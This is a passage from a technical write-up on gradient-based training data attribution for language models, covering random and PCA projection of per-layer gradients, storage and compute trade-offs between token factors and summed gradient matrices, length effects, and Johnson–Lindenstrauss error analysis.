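Projecting each covariance matrix separately therefore gives the projected curvature. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer with 64 dimensions a side, the four combinations need very different amounts of storage for the curvature:

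| Entries in the curvature matrices | Unfactored | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 281 trillion | 33.6 million |
| Two-sided projection | 16.8 million | 8,192 |

The combination in the last cell is the smallest, but it relies on K-FAC's assumption that the activations and output gradients vary independently. Projection reduces the unfactored matrix to 16.8 million entries, which is usually small enough to make that assumption unnecessary.

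### TrackStar's version

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues ran on all of C4, uses the same two-sided projection but applies it to groups of layers. Their 8-billion-parameter model has 32 blocks, and they join the gradient matrices in sets of four consecutive blocks, keeping attention weights separate from feed-forward weights. This makes 16 groups. Each group's joined matrix G becomes P_out G P_inᵀ, where each projection matrix has 64 rows. The result is 4,096 values per group and 65,536 for the whole model, about one-fourteenth of what LoGra stores when it keeps 4,096 values for each of 224 layers.

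The entries of the projection matrices are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/64. Because the matrices have 64 rows, this variance makes the projected dot product an unbiased estimate of the original one.

Joining matrices makes several layers share the same 4,096 values. Suppose that two gradient matrices G₁ and G₂ stand side by side, and split P_in into the columns R₁ and R₂ that multiply each of them. Then

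P_out [G₁ G₂] P_inᵀ = P_out G₁ R₁ᵀ + P_out G₂ R₂ᵀ

so the system is adding together separate projections of the two layers. In a dot product between two texts, unwanted terms appear that compare one text's gradient in the first layer with the other's in the second. These terms average to zero over random matrices, but they add noise to any single draw. Sindlinger and colleagues also use a matrix for each side but project the gradient of each module separately, which avoids these terms.

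TrackStar also rescales the gradient before projecting it, dividing each entry by √V, where V is the optimizer's running estimate of that entry's average squared value. This stops a few weights with unusually large gradients from dominating the scores. The order matters because each projected value mixes all the entries in its group, so TrackStar couldn't rescale them individually afterward.

This division generally rules out the shortcut of projecting tokens first, because a gradient that was an outer product of two vectors usually stops being one when each entry has its own divisor. A system then has to build the full gradient, divide each entry and multiply the result by the two projection matrices. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the two multiplications take about 1.1 billion steps, far fewer than the 68.7 billion of dense projection, but the system again has to store the full gradient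 in memory.

Chang and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimizer for which there is a way around this. To save memory, Adafactor normally keeps only one average for each row and each column of a weight matrix and estimates V from their product. If Vᵢⱼ = rᵢcⱼ, then

δᵢaⱼ / √Vᵢⱼ = (δᵢ/√rᵢ)(aⱼ/√cⱼ)

and a system can rescale each side before projecting it, without building the gradient. Adam, the more common optimizer, keeps a separate estimate for every weight, so the division doesn't split in this way.

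### Every gradient needs the same matrices

The dot product of two projected gradients estimates the dot product of the original gradients only if both were projected with the same P_in and P_out. Suppose a system projects a training gradient g with a random matrix P and a query gradient q with an independent random matrix P′. If the entries of both matrices have mean zero, then (Pg)·(P′q) averages to zero over random draws of the matrices, for every g and q. The scores are therefore noise, even if the query is a copy of the training text. A mismatch on only one side, such as the same P_in but a different P_out, has the same effect.

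This mistake causes no error message, because the vectors still have the right length, and the scores look plausible. It can happen if a program draws new matrices each time it starts, so that it projects queries with different matrices from those it used for the training data. It can also happen within a single index. Training programs often give each GPU its own random seed, and if an indexing job does the same, each GPU projects its share of the data differently. A query's matrices can then match those of at most one share, and a curvature matrix computed from the pooled gradients mixes unrelated coordinates.

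The usual remedy is to fix the random seed. In the TRAK code shown in *dattri* (2024), an earlier attribution library, the projection function takes a seed specific to the model checkpoint. But P_in and P_out also have to be independent of each other. If a program resets the same seed before drawing each matrix, the two matrices will be identical in a square layer. This biases the estimate by adding terms to its expected value that contain dot products of activations with output gradients, such as (a·δ)(a′·δ′)/k, where k is the number of rows in each projection matrix.

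The same seed can also produce different numbers on a CPU and a GPU, or after a software update. Saving the matrices with the index is safer and takes only about 1 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Matrices built from principal components depend on the data, so no seed can reproduce them, and saving them is the simplest option.

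## How sequence length decides what to keep

After capturing a text's input activations and output gradients, a system can store either these token factors or only the summed gradient matrix. Both give the same dot products, so the choice affects only how much storage and computation the system needs and what it can calculate later.

For a text of T tokens, the factors of one layer hold T(n_in + n_out) numbers. The matrix holds n_in × n_out numbers, however long the text is. As Liu and colleagues point out, the factors are therefore smaller only if

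T < n_in n_out / (n_in + n_out)

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this threshold is (4,096 × 4,096) / (4,096 + 4,096), or 2,048 tokens. For any square layer, it is half the width. A feed-forward layer in Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, has a threshold of about 3,186 tokens. Most training texts are shorter than that, so without projection, the factors usually take less space than the full gradient.

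### Projection reverses the choice

If a two-sided projection keeps 64 dimensions on each side, the same rule gives a threshold of (64 × 64) / (64 + 64) = 32 tokens, down from 2,048. The threshold falls by the reduction factor f, here 64, because projection shortens each stored vector by a factor of f but shrinks the matrix by a factor of f².

A text of 512 tokens lies between the two thresholds:

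| Numbers stored for one 4,096 by 4,096 layer | Token factors | Summed gradient matrix |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 4.2 million | 16.8 million |
| 64 dimensions a side | 65,536 | 4,096 |

The factors take a quarter of the matrix's space without projection, but 16 times its space with projection. After projection, the factors are smaller only for texts with fewer than 32 tokens. Few training texts are that short, so an index of projected gradients should nearly always store matrices. A larger projection raises the threshold, to 256 tokens at 512 dimensions a side.

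Matrices are also easier to organize on disk, because every text takes the same number of values and the index can store each text as a table row. LoRIF, which compresses projected gradients further, also starts from the summed matrix. Li and colleagues contrast this with methods that keep the exact activations and output gradients from a training run.

### Comparing two batches

Attribution takes compute as well as storage. Suppose a system has to compare every text in a batch of B₁ with every text in a batch of B₂, where each text has T tokens.

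With token factors, each pair of texts has T² pairs of tokens. Each pair of tokens needs a dot product of activations and a dot product of output gradients, which together take n_in + n_out multiplications. The total is about

B₁B₂T²(n_in + n_out)

With matrices, the system first builds one for each text, which takes T n_in n_out multiplications. It then compares each pair of texts with n_in n_out more. The total is

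(B₁ + B₂)T n_in n_out + B₁B₂ n_in n_out

If the texts double in length, the factored route takes four times as much work. The cost of building matrices only doubles, and the cost of comparing them doesn't change. The system also builds each matrix once, however many texts it compares it with, so large batches favour matrices. For 512-token texts in the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the number of multiplications is:

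| Texts compared | Token factors | Summed gradient matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 query with 8 training texts | 17 billion | 77 billion |
| 64 queries with 64 training texts | 8,796 billion | 1,168 billion |

When batches are so large that the computation needed to build the matrices hardly matters, using factors takes less computation only if T² is below the storage threshold, which in this layer means texts of up to 45 tokens. After projection to 64 dimensions a side, using matrices takes less computation even for a single pair of texts once they are longer than about 64 tokens.

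Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, estimates the resources needed to use factors or build matrices for each layer and operation, then uses the option that needs fewer. They tested this on Pythia-410M with unprojected gradients, comparing one query with batches of eight texts of 32 to 2,048 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also ran two other versions of the same code, one that always used factors and one that always built matrices.

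For sequences of 32 to 512 tokens, always building matrices took 16–50% longer than choosing adaptively. At 2,048 tokens, always using factors took about 17% longer. The adaptive version was never more than about 2.8% slower than the faster of the two fixed versions. These results fit the formulas, by which the switch from factors to matrices falls between 500 and 900 tokens for this model's layers.

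The difference in memory was larger. At 32 tokens, the version that always built matrices had 4.8 times the peak memory of the adaptive one. This figure covers everything on the GPU, including the model, so the ratio for the gradients alone must be higher. For a 1,024 by 1,024 layer, the storage formula gives a ratio of 16.

The test used one small model, one GPU and one query. With more queries, matrices should become the faster choice at shorter lengths. The test also has little bearing on an index of projected gradients, where the sequence is nearly always long enough to make matrices the better choice.

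### What the sum discards

Many different sets of token factors have the same sum, so the matrix no longer shows which tokens made a text influential.

With the factors, this is easy to compute. Let R be the query's gradient matrix for one layer, after any curvature correction. The contribution of training token t is

sₜ = δₜᵀ R aₜ

and adding up sₜ over the tokens gives the text's score for that layer. In the worked example with two training tokens, R has the rows (2, 1, 0) and (7, 3, 1). The first token has a = (1, 0, 2) and δ = (1, −1), so Ra = (2, 9) and its score is 2 − 9 = −7, as before. Adding the scores for each token across layers gives the token's contribution for the whole model.

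Liu and colleagues give an example in which the total is misleading. In the query, Pythia-410M has to complete a sentence saying that *South of Heaven* is an album by the thrash metal band Slayer. One training passage discusses the album's slow tempo and mentions the band by name. Under the plain dot product, the first token of "Slayer" has the highest score in the passage, 3.6 times that of the runner-up. Yet the passage scores −82 in total, because negative contributions from other tokens outweigh the positive ones. With either a K-FAC or an EK-FAC correction, the total is positive, and the first token of "Slayer" scores 35.7 times as high as the runner-up with K-FAC and 7.3 times as high with EK-FAC.

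*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* measures how much this kind of dilution can damage a ranking. Its benchmark fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the model can only have learned an answer from the documents that state it. One test used 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus an equal number of distractors that copied the wording of the queries. It measured recall, the share of a query's 50 source documents that ranked in its top 50.

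The test varied the loss and whether a document's score averaged all of its tokens or only the ten with the highest scores. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). A token predicted with 99% probability therefore gets only 1% of the weight it would have under the negative log-odds, even if it states the fact in question.

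| Recall with the plain dot product | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

A store of summed matrices can use the negative log-odds as the loss, because changing the loss changes the output gradients before the system computes the sums. It can't use the top ten tokens, because the query determines which tokens those are.

Whether that matters depends on the data. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, the same researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the negative log-odds, using only the top ten tokens changed the drop in accuracy by at most six percentage points in either direction. The invented documents state each fact in a few words, which probably favours selecting tokens.

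Token scores can be computed from projected factors, as the benchmark did using LoGra's projections with 16 dimensions per side. It did not compute them from TRAK's dense projection, which starts from the gradient of the whole document. Quirke and colleagues' library can store gradients for each token as well as for each sequence. But after projection, storing per-token data in either form takes far more space than storing summed matrices.

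Another option, which takes less storage, is to store matrices, use them to find a few hundred promising texts, and run the model again on those texts to recapture their factors. This misses any relevant text that the matrices rank too low to make the shortlist. In one benchmark case, a document that stated the answer ranked 582nd out of 1,000 under the usual loss and first under the negative log-odds.

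A token score also doesn't predict the effect of deleting the token, because deletion would change the activations of every later token, and the formula takes those activations as given. Quirke and colleagues tested token-level attribution by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and scored each token's effect on a biosecurity benchmark. Filtering out the top-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on the benchmark by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. However, their scores came from MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the whole training run, so the result doesn't validate scores from stored factors.

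### Truncated and packed texts

Builders often cut long texts to a fixed length to save time and memory. Cutting a text at 512 tokens removes the factors of every later token. In a language model that reads from left to right, the remaining tokens keep the same activations, but their output gradients change because they no longer include those tokens' effect on predictions after the cut. The result is the exact gradient of the shortened text, which differs from the first 512 terms of the full text's gradient.

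There is little evidence on how much truncation changes a ranking. *Spokes* (2026), a study of selecting diverse pretraining data, cut all texts to 768 tokens when comparing selection methods. Before truncation, the texts selected by their gradients averaged 1,482 tokens, compared with 1,230 for a random sample and 1,136 for a method based on text embeddings. The study attributes the extra length to the natural diversity of the data, since the limit applied to every text. But length could still have influenced the selection, because the median length in a random sample was 710 tokens, so more than half of the texts were too short to be cut. The study also didn't compare gradient rankings with and without truncation.

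Packing joins several documents into one training sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. The summed matrix of a packed sequence combines all its documents, so unrelated documents can obscure a relevant one. A system that has the token factors can avoid this by computing a separate sum for each document.

Whether this gives each document's own gradient depends on whether tokens can attend across document boundaries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes packing documents into sequences of 16,000 tokens, with position numbers that restart at each document and attention restricted to tokens in the same document. With this mask, no gradient flows between documents, and the separate sums are exact. Without it, a later document's tokens can attend to an earlier document, so the earlier document's output gradients include contributions from the later one's loss. The sums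 still add up to the gradient of the sequence, but each document's sum is no longer the gradient of its own loss.

The storage rule should also use document length. For an unprojected 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the threshold is 2,048 tokens. A full 16,000-token sequence is far above that, but many of the documents inside the sequence may be below it.

Beam's developers also split documents that are too long for one sequence, and they change the split points every epoch. An index built from one fixed set of pieces therefore represents only some of the contexts in which the model saw the text. Nobody appears to have measured how packing or changing the split points affects attribution scores.

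### How length changes the size of a gradient

The effect of length on gradient size is better documented, and it depends on whether the loss sums or averages the token losses. If every token's gradient has the same size and direction, their sum grows in proportion to the sequence length T and their average stays the same. If equal-sized gradients are at right angles to one another, the sum grows as √T and the average shrinks as 1/√T. Dot products therefore tend to favour long texts when the loss is summed and short ones when it is averaged.

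*In Good GRACEs* (2025), a study of training models on text written by other models, found that the gradient averaged over T tokens shrinks roughly as 1/log T. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens would then reduce the average by a third and increase the sum nearly sevenfold. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) also found smaller gradients for examples with more answer tokens, at every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run.

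The effect is large enough to spoil a selection. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, averages the loss over the answer. The paper selected 5% of a training pool for each of three benchmarks, once with dot products and once with cosine similarity, which scales all gradients to the same norm. Randomly selected texts averaged 105.4 tokens.

| Benchmark | Average length, dot product | Average length, cosine | Score, random data | Score, dot product | Score, cosine |
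|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.3 | 15.1 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 19.7 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 19.0 | 101.2 | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 |

With dot products, the selected examples were so short that the model did worse than with random data on two of the three benchmarks. Chang and colleagues had the opposite problem on C4, with long documents, and cosine similarity helped there too. Cosine similarity also makes the choice between summing and averaging irrelevant, because dividing a gradient by T doesn't change its direction. A system that uses plain dot products can store T with each matrix and convert between sums and averages later.

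Scaling may not remove every effect of length. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) used cosine similarity and still found that benchmarks with shorter answers had higher average influence scores. The correlation was −0.769 across six benchmarks, with a seventh left out because it did not fit the pattern. Across individual questions the correlation was only −0.083, and no benchmark had a clear negative trend within it.

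The six benchmarks differ in many ways besides length, and answer format is a likely alternative explanation. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of letters, or structured data. After correction for noise, gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while gradients from the same questions in different types of format had a similarity near zero. MMLU, which had the shortest answers and the highest influence scores, is a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, so its short answers also share a format.

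### Prompt tokens without a loss of their own

In instruction tuning, each example has a prompt and an answer. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes the conventional practice of setting the loss on the prompt tokens to zero so that the model learns only to produce the answer.

Prompt tokens generally contribute to the gradient even when the loss covers only the answer, so a system can't assume it is safe to skip them. The answer tokens attend to the prompt, so changing a prompt token's vector in one layer changes what the answer tokens receive from it in the next, and therefore changes the loss. The backward pass carries this effect back to the prompt, so the output gradients at the prompt tokens are generally not zero.

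The last block is a partial exception. No later block attends to the prompt, so most of the last block's layers have zero output gradients at prompt positions. The layers that produce keys and values still have nonzero gradients there, because the answer tokens use the prompt's keys and values within the block. The final prompt token doesn't have these zero gradients, because the model predicts the first answer token from that position and that prediction contributes to the loss.

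T in the storage rule must therefore include the prompt tokens as well. In FLAN V2, one of the datasets that *LESS* draws on, the average prompt has 355.7 tokens and the average answer 31.2, or about 387 in total. With 64 dimensions a side, the factors for an example of that length take 12 times the space of the matrix. If T included only the answer, it would fall just below the threshold of 32 tokens, and the factors would wrongly appear smaller.

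A system could save space by storing only the answer's factors, but the resulting attribution scores would leave out the prompt's part of the gradient. No one seems to have measured the size of that part directly. *TokenSeek* (2026), a method for fine-tuning with less memory, used gradients to score each token's importance. In six instruction-tuning examples of 126 to 1,067 tokens, tokens towards the answer scored higher. That suggests the answer matters more per token, but a prompt with ten times as many tokens could still contribute a substantial share of the gradient. If the system stores summed matrices instead, leaving out the prompt saves no space.

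## Choosing the projection matrices and estimating their error

P_in and P_out can be random or fitted to the data. Random matrices give the correct dot product on average, but an index uses only one draw, so its accuracy depends on how much the dot product varies from draw to draw.

### The guarantee for dense projection

For dense projection, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives the answer. Take a vector x and a random matrix P with D rows and independent entries, scaled so that ‖Px‖² equals ‖x‖² on average. The probability that ‖Px‖² is wrong by more than a fraction ε is below η if

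D ≥ C log(1/η) / ε²

where C is a constant. According to Bamberger, Krahmer and Ward (2021), in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings with Kronecker Structure*, no choice of random matrix can improve on this except in the constant.

The statement covers one vector. Applying it to the difference between every pair of N gradients gives the earlier requirement that D grow with log N, so going from a thousand gradients to a million at most doubles D.

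Attribution needs dot products rather than distances. Because q·g = (‖q + g‖² − ‖q − g‖²)/4, a projection that preserves the norms of sums and differences also preserves dot products. For two gradients of norm 1, the error is at most ε, but if they are almost perpendicular, their true dot product may be smaller than ε.

### What a Kronecker product changes

The lemma assumes that the rows of P are independent, but the rows of a Kronecker product are not. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer projected to 64 dimensions on each side, 524,288 random numbers determine all 68.7 billion entries of P_in ⊗ P_out.

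Jin, Kolda and Ward (2019), in *Faster Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms via Kronecker Products*, analysed a related projection, a fast transform for vectors that are Kronecker products. It flips the signs of each factor's entries at random, applies a Fourier transform to each factor, and keeps a random sample of D entries from the Kronecker product of the transformed factors. They proved that, with two factors, the transform preserves the norms of p vectors if D is of order (log p)³/ε², leaving out smaller logarithmic terms. The ordinary fast transform needs only log p in place of (log p)³. They attribute the difference to reduced randomness. For our layer, the Kronecker version would use 8,192 random signs, compared with 16.8 million for the ordinary one.

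Jin and colleagues suspected that their bound was pessimistic. Bamberger and colleagues reduced (log p)³ to (log p)² and proved that this transform can't do better in general. Their proof constructs a set of vectors that includes every possible sign pattern on a small block of entries, so one vector in the set always cancels the signs the transform draws. The transform concentrates that vector into a small fraction of the entries, so too small a sample will probably miss them all and return zero. This is a worst case, because real gradients don't come in sets designed to match the random signs.

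LoGra's projection has a different weakness. It keeps all 4,096 products of 64 projected inputs and 64 projected output gradients, instead of sampling from the products of two full-length vectors. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* shows that each side then has to be accurate by itself, so an error of ε requires a number of dimensions proportional to 1/ε² on each side. Their product, the total D, therefore grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error may take 16 times as many values with a two-sided projection, compared with the four times that dense projection needs.

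### The error for a single gradient

These results omit the constants, so they can't be used to calculate the error at 64 dimensions per side. For Gaussian matrices, the error can be calculated exactly with the formula below, which we derived ourselves.

Any matrix is a sum of outer products of perpendicular unit vectors, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Let sᵢ be the singular values of the summed gradient matrix ∇W, and define

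r = Σ sᵢ⁴ / (Σ sᵢ²)²

A rank-one gradient, such as that of a single token, has r = 1, and a gradient with m equal singular values has r = 1/m.

Now scale ∇W so that its squared norm, Σ sᵢ², is 1. Let the entries of P_in and P_out be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1/k_in and 1/k_out. The squared norm of the projected gradient then averages 1, and its variance has two parts:

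1. Projecting the input side gives B = ∇W P_inᵀ. The squared norm of B is Σ sᵢ²‖vᵢ‖², where the vᵢ are independent random vectors whose squared norms have mean 1 and variance 2/k_in. The variance of this sum is 2r/k_in.
2. For a given B, projecting the output side adds a variance of (2/k_out) tr((BBᵀ)²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average of this trace over all P_in is r + (1 + r)/k_in.

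Adding the two parts gives

relative variance = 2r(1/k_in + 1/k_out) + 2(1 + r)/(k_in k_out)

For a dense Gaussian projection, the relative variance of the squared norm is 2/D for every gradient. The table shows the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

| Gradient | 64 a side (D = 4,096) | 128 a side (D = 16,384) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, r = 1 | 25% | 18% |
| Two-sided, r = 0.1 | 8.2% | 5.7% |
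| Two-sided, r = 0.01 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Dense, any r | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The accuracy of the projection depends on the gradient's rank. With one token, the gradient is the rank-one matrix δaᵀ, whose squared norm is ‖a‖²‖δ‖². The projection estimates each factor from only 64 numbers, with a relative standard deviation of 18%, so their product has a relative standard deviation of 25%. Multiplying the two projected vectors out into 4,096 values adds no information, and a dense projection to 32 values would be just as accurate.

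Longer texts can do better because their gradients add up many outer products, but r stays high if a few of these dominate. A builder can measure r from the token factors. Let K_a be the matrix of dot products between every pair of a text's input activations, and K_δ the same for its output gradients. Then

r = tr((K_a K_δ)²) / (tr(K_a K_δ))²

For the two-token training text in the earlier worked example, this is 468/576, or 0.81. LoRIF saves space by storing each projected gradient as a few pairs of vectors. This works best when a few singular values dominate, but that is also when two-sided projection is least accurate.

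The error in a projected dot product depends on how the two gradients are related. For two one-token gradients of norm 1, the true dot product is zero if either their activations or their output gradients are perpendicular. The projected value has a standard deviation of 1.6% when both are perpendicular, the same as for dense projection, but 13% when the activations are identical and only the output gradients are perpendicular. The largest errors therefore affect training examples that match the query in activations or output gradients but not both.

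The tensor random projection, an older design that Jin and colleagues describe, lies between the two. Each of its D rows is the Kronecker product of its own pair of random vectors. A similar calculation gives it a standard deviation of √(8/D) for a one-token gradient, or 4.4% at D = 4,096. But it takes 33.6 million multiplications per token in our layer, 64 times as many as LoGra and about as many as the layer's forward and backward passes.

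The kind of random matrix seems to matter less than how many dimensions the projection keeps. Hu and colleagues compared Gaussian and sparse random matrices on a fine-tuned GPT-2, choosing the best damping for each. With 64 dimensions per side, the linear datamodeling scores were 0.234 for Gaussian and 0.239 for sparse matrices. With 16 per side, they fell to 0.119 and 0.124.

### How errors average out over layers

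An attribution score adds up the dot products from all layers. If each layer has its own random matrices, the errors are independent and partly cancel. If 224 layers contribute equally and each has a 25% error, the total squared norm has an error of 25%/√224, or 1.7%.

Real layers don't contribute equally to the squared norm. If one layer accounts for half of it, that layer's error alone makes the total uncertain by 13%. A dot product can also be small because positive and negative contributions from different layers cancel, and the error may then be large compared with the score.

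The matrices need to differ between layers for this to work. Many layers in a language model have the same shape, so a program that resets its random seed before each layer will give them identical matrices. The layers' errors can then be correlated, especially if activations point in similar directions from one layer to the next. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving each layer its own base seed and using it to derive a different seed for each side.

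### Preserved norms can still give the wrong influence

A projected system inverts PHPᵀ instead of H, which can cause errors even if the projection preserves every distance. As Hu and colleagues explain, multiplying a vector in the projected subspace by H can produce a component outside that subspace, and PHPᵀ omits that component.

Suppose a model has two weights, H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the gradients q and g are both (1, 0). A projection that keeps only the first weight preserves both gradients exactly, but it changes the influence qᵀH⁻¹g from 2/3 to 1/2. The projected influence is too small because the projected model lacks the second weight, which in the full model can adjust when the first one moves, making the loss less steep.

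*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* shows that, without damping, the projected influence is exact only if the projection sends no nonzero vector in the range of the curvature matrix to zero. The number of projected dimensions, D, must therefore be at least the rank of that matrix, which for a large network is usually close to the number of training examples. An index of a million examples would then need about a million values for each example. With fewer dimensions, some gradients that have real influence project to zero.

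Damping removes this barrier. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix and λ is the damping constant, the effective dimension is

d = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)

An eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. Eigenvalues of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001 with λ = 0.1 give d = 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.5 + 0.01, or about 2.4, although the rank is 4. For a projection matrix with independent rows, D must be of order d/ε². Errors in the flat directions have little effect, because damping dominates the curvature there.

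The paper proves a similar result for two-sided projection, with a separate effective dimension for each side. The proof assumes that the curvature itself is a K-FAC product, so it doesn't directly cover LoGra, which computes an unfactored curvature matrix after projecting.

Part of a new query's gradient may be perpendicular to every training gradient, and that part should have no influence. Random projection mixes it with the rest, so some of it leaks into the score. The leakage shrinks as 1/√D, but the bound on it grows quickly as damping gets weaker.

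The researchers tested the theory on three small image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples. They used sparse projections without Kronecker structure. Once D reached roughly the effective dimension, the error began to fall as predicted. Stronger damping brought the projected scores closer to the unprojected ones, but the linear datamodeling score was usually highest at an intermediate λ. They therefore recommend first choosing λ by testing attribution quality on a validation set with a large D, then setting D to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension at that λ. It is not yet known whether the same multiples suit a two-sided projection of a language model.

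### Using principal components instead

Choe and colleagues also fitted the matrices to the data. Their reasoning starts from a curvature matrix that averages the outer products of the training gradients. For such a matrix, the squared component of a training gradient along the eigenvector eᵢ averages λᵢ. We can therefore write that component as cᵢ√λᵢ, where cᵢ² averages about 1. If c′ᵢ is the corresponding number for the query, the damped influence becomes

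qᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g = Σ [λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ)] cᵢ c′ᵢ

The factors in square brackets sum to the effective dimension. With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 keeps 99% of its contribution, and one with curvature 0.001 keeps 1%. Damping is therefore a soft cut-off, and projecting onto the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues is a hard one. The argument assumes that query gradients have the same distribution as training gradients, which Choe and colleagues justify by noting that the model generated their query texts. The argument supports projecting onto top eigenvectors better than random projection, because a random matrix doesn't favour directions with high curvature.

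Finding the eigenvectors of the full curvature matrix is impractical, so P_in and P_out hold the top eigenvectors of K-FAC's two covariance matrices instead. This is principal component analysis (PCA) on each side, without subtracting the mean. The covariances must be computed before the gradients can be projected, so at least a sample of the data goes through the model twice.

The top eigenvectors on each side don't always combine into the top eigenvectors overall. Under K-FAC, each overall eigenvalue is the product of an input-side eigenvalue and an output-side eigenvalue. Suppose the input side has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.5, and the output side has 10, 8 and 6. Keeping the top two on each side retains the products 1,000, 800, 10 and 8, but loses the third-largest product, 100 × 6 = 600.

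Choe and colleagues compared PCA with random matrices, using 128 dimensions on each side. PCA gave more accurate attributions for a simple network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It didn't help for GPT-2 on WikiText, so they used random matrices for their larger language models.

They suggest that weight sharing is the reason. Because a text's gradient is a sum over tokens, its outer product with itself includes terms that pair different tokens. Their PCA used the K-FAC formula for a simple network that uses each weight once per example. That formula has no such terms, so its top eigenvectors may not be the directions in which GPT-2's curvature is largest. Convolutional networks also share weights, but K-FAC has a version designed for them. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and one small language model is little evidence about language models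 in general.

Random projection adds noise around the right answer, while PCA always discards the same directions. In the two-weight example above, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and their directions contribute 1/6 and 1/2 to the influence. Keeping only the direction with the larger eigenvalue gives 1/6, which is further from the true 2/3 than the 1/2 from keeping only the first weight. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) suggests that low-curvature directions can matter a lot for predicting the effect of removing an example. If so, a projection can closely approximate a heavily damped score and still miss real effects.

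### Adam's scaling has to come before projection

Some attribution methods compare the updates that examples would cause instead of their raw gradients. With Adam, these can be very different. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Given an example's gradient γ for that weight, the new averages are

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)γ and v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)γ²

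where β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1. After a correction for the early steps of training, the update is proportional to m′/(√v′ + ε), where ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

As with TrackStar's rescaling, a system can't apply this rule after projection. Suppose the divisors for two weights are 1 and 4, and the projection adds the two entries together. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) both project to 7. Dividing first gives (3, 1) and (4, 0.75), which project to 4 and 4.75, but a system that has only the 7 can't tell which of these is correct. Adam makes this harder because v′ depends on the example's own gradient, so the divisors differ between examples.

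A coordinate mask avoids the problem by keeping only a fixed random selection of the gradient's entries. Each stored number still belongs to one weight, so the system can use that weight's Adam averages, m and v. Liu and colleagues compute each selected entry from the token factors, with one multiplication per token. They apply Adam's rule during training because it needs m and v from the step at which the model saw the example.

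A mask can miss a gradient's largest entries. If the entries follow a normal distribution, a mask of 4,096 entries estimates the squared norm about as well as a dense projection of the same size. But if only one entry in a thousand is nonzero, and those entries have equal magnitude, the standard deviation of the mask's estimate rises from 2.2% to 49% of the true value. A dense projection is not affected, because every projected value includes every entry.

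Liu and colleagues tested masks with AdamW-influence, a method that follows each example's effect through the later steps of the AdamW optimizer. They trained three language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on 512 short texts, then retrained them with 50 of the texts left out one at a time to measure the changes in loss. For each prediction, they averaged the scores from ten non-overlapping masks. Increasing the masks from 512 to 8,192 entries per layer improved the correlation between predicted and actual changes for all three models, but attribution took two to three times as long.

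## Making the projection cheaper with masks and sparse matrices

In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer projected to 64 dimensions per side, multiplying by LoGra's dense matrices takes 524,288 multiplications per token, while the outer product afterwards takes only 4,096. FactGraSS (Hu et al., NeurIPS 2025) avoids most of these multiplications by replacing the dense matrices with masks, which keep some coordinates and drop the rest, and then shortening the result with a sparse matrix, whose entries are mostly zero.

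### Projecting with additions and subtractions

A dense random matrix spreads each entry of a gradient over all D outputs. A sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform (SJLT) sends each entry to only s randomly chosen outputs, with random signs. With s = 1, a program starts with D zeros and adds or subtracts each gradient entry at one random position.

Suppose we project (1, −1, 4, −1) to two values, using randomly drawn positions and signs. In this draw, we add the first entry to position 1 and subtract the fourth from it, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. We add the third entry to position 2 and subtract the second from it, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The result is (2, 5).

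This takes s additions for each nonzero entry, however large D is. A dense matrix takes D multiplications for each.

*A Sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós, 2010) proved the usual guarantee for a version that first splits each input entry into several smaller copies, so that no single value is large. *Sparser Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Kane and Nelson, 2010) improved on this result. For an error of ε, the share of nonzero entries in the matrix has to be on the order of ε. Hu and colleagues set s = 1 for speed, which at D = 4,096 leaves one entry in 4,096 nonzero. That is far below the share the theory requires, although they found small errors in practice.

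The danger is a collision. If two equal entries make up the whole gradient and land in the same position, its squared norm either doubles or falls to zero. But the chance of this is only 1/D. For s = 1, the relative variance of the squared norm works out as

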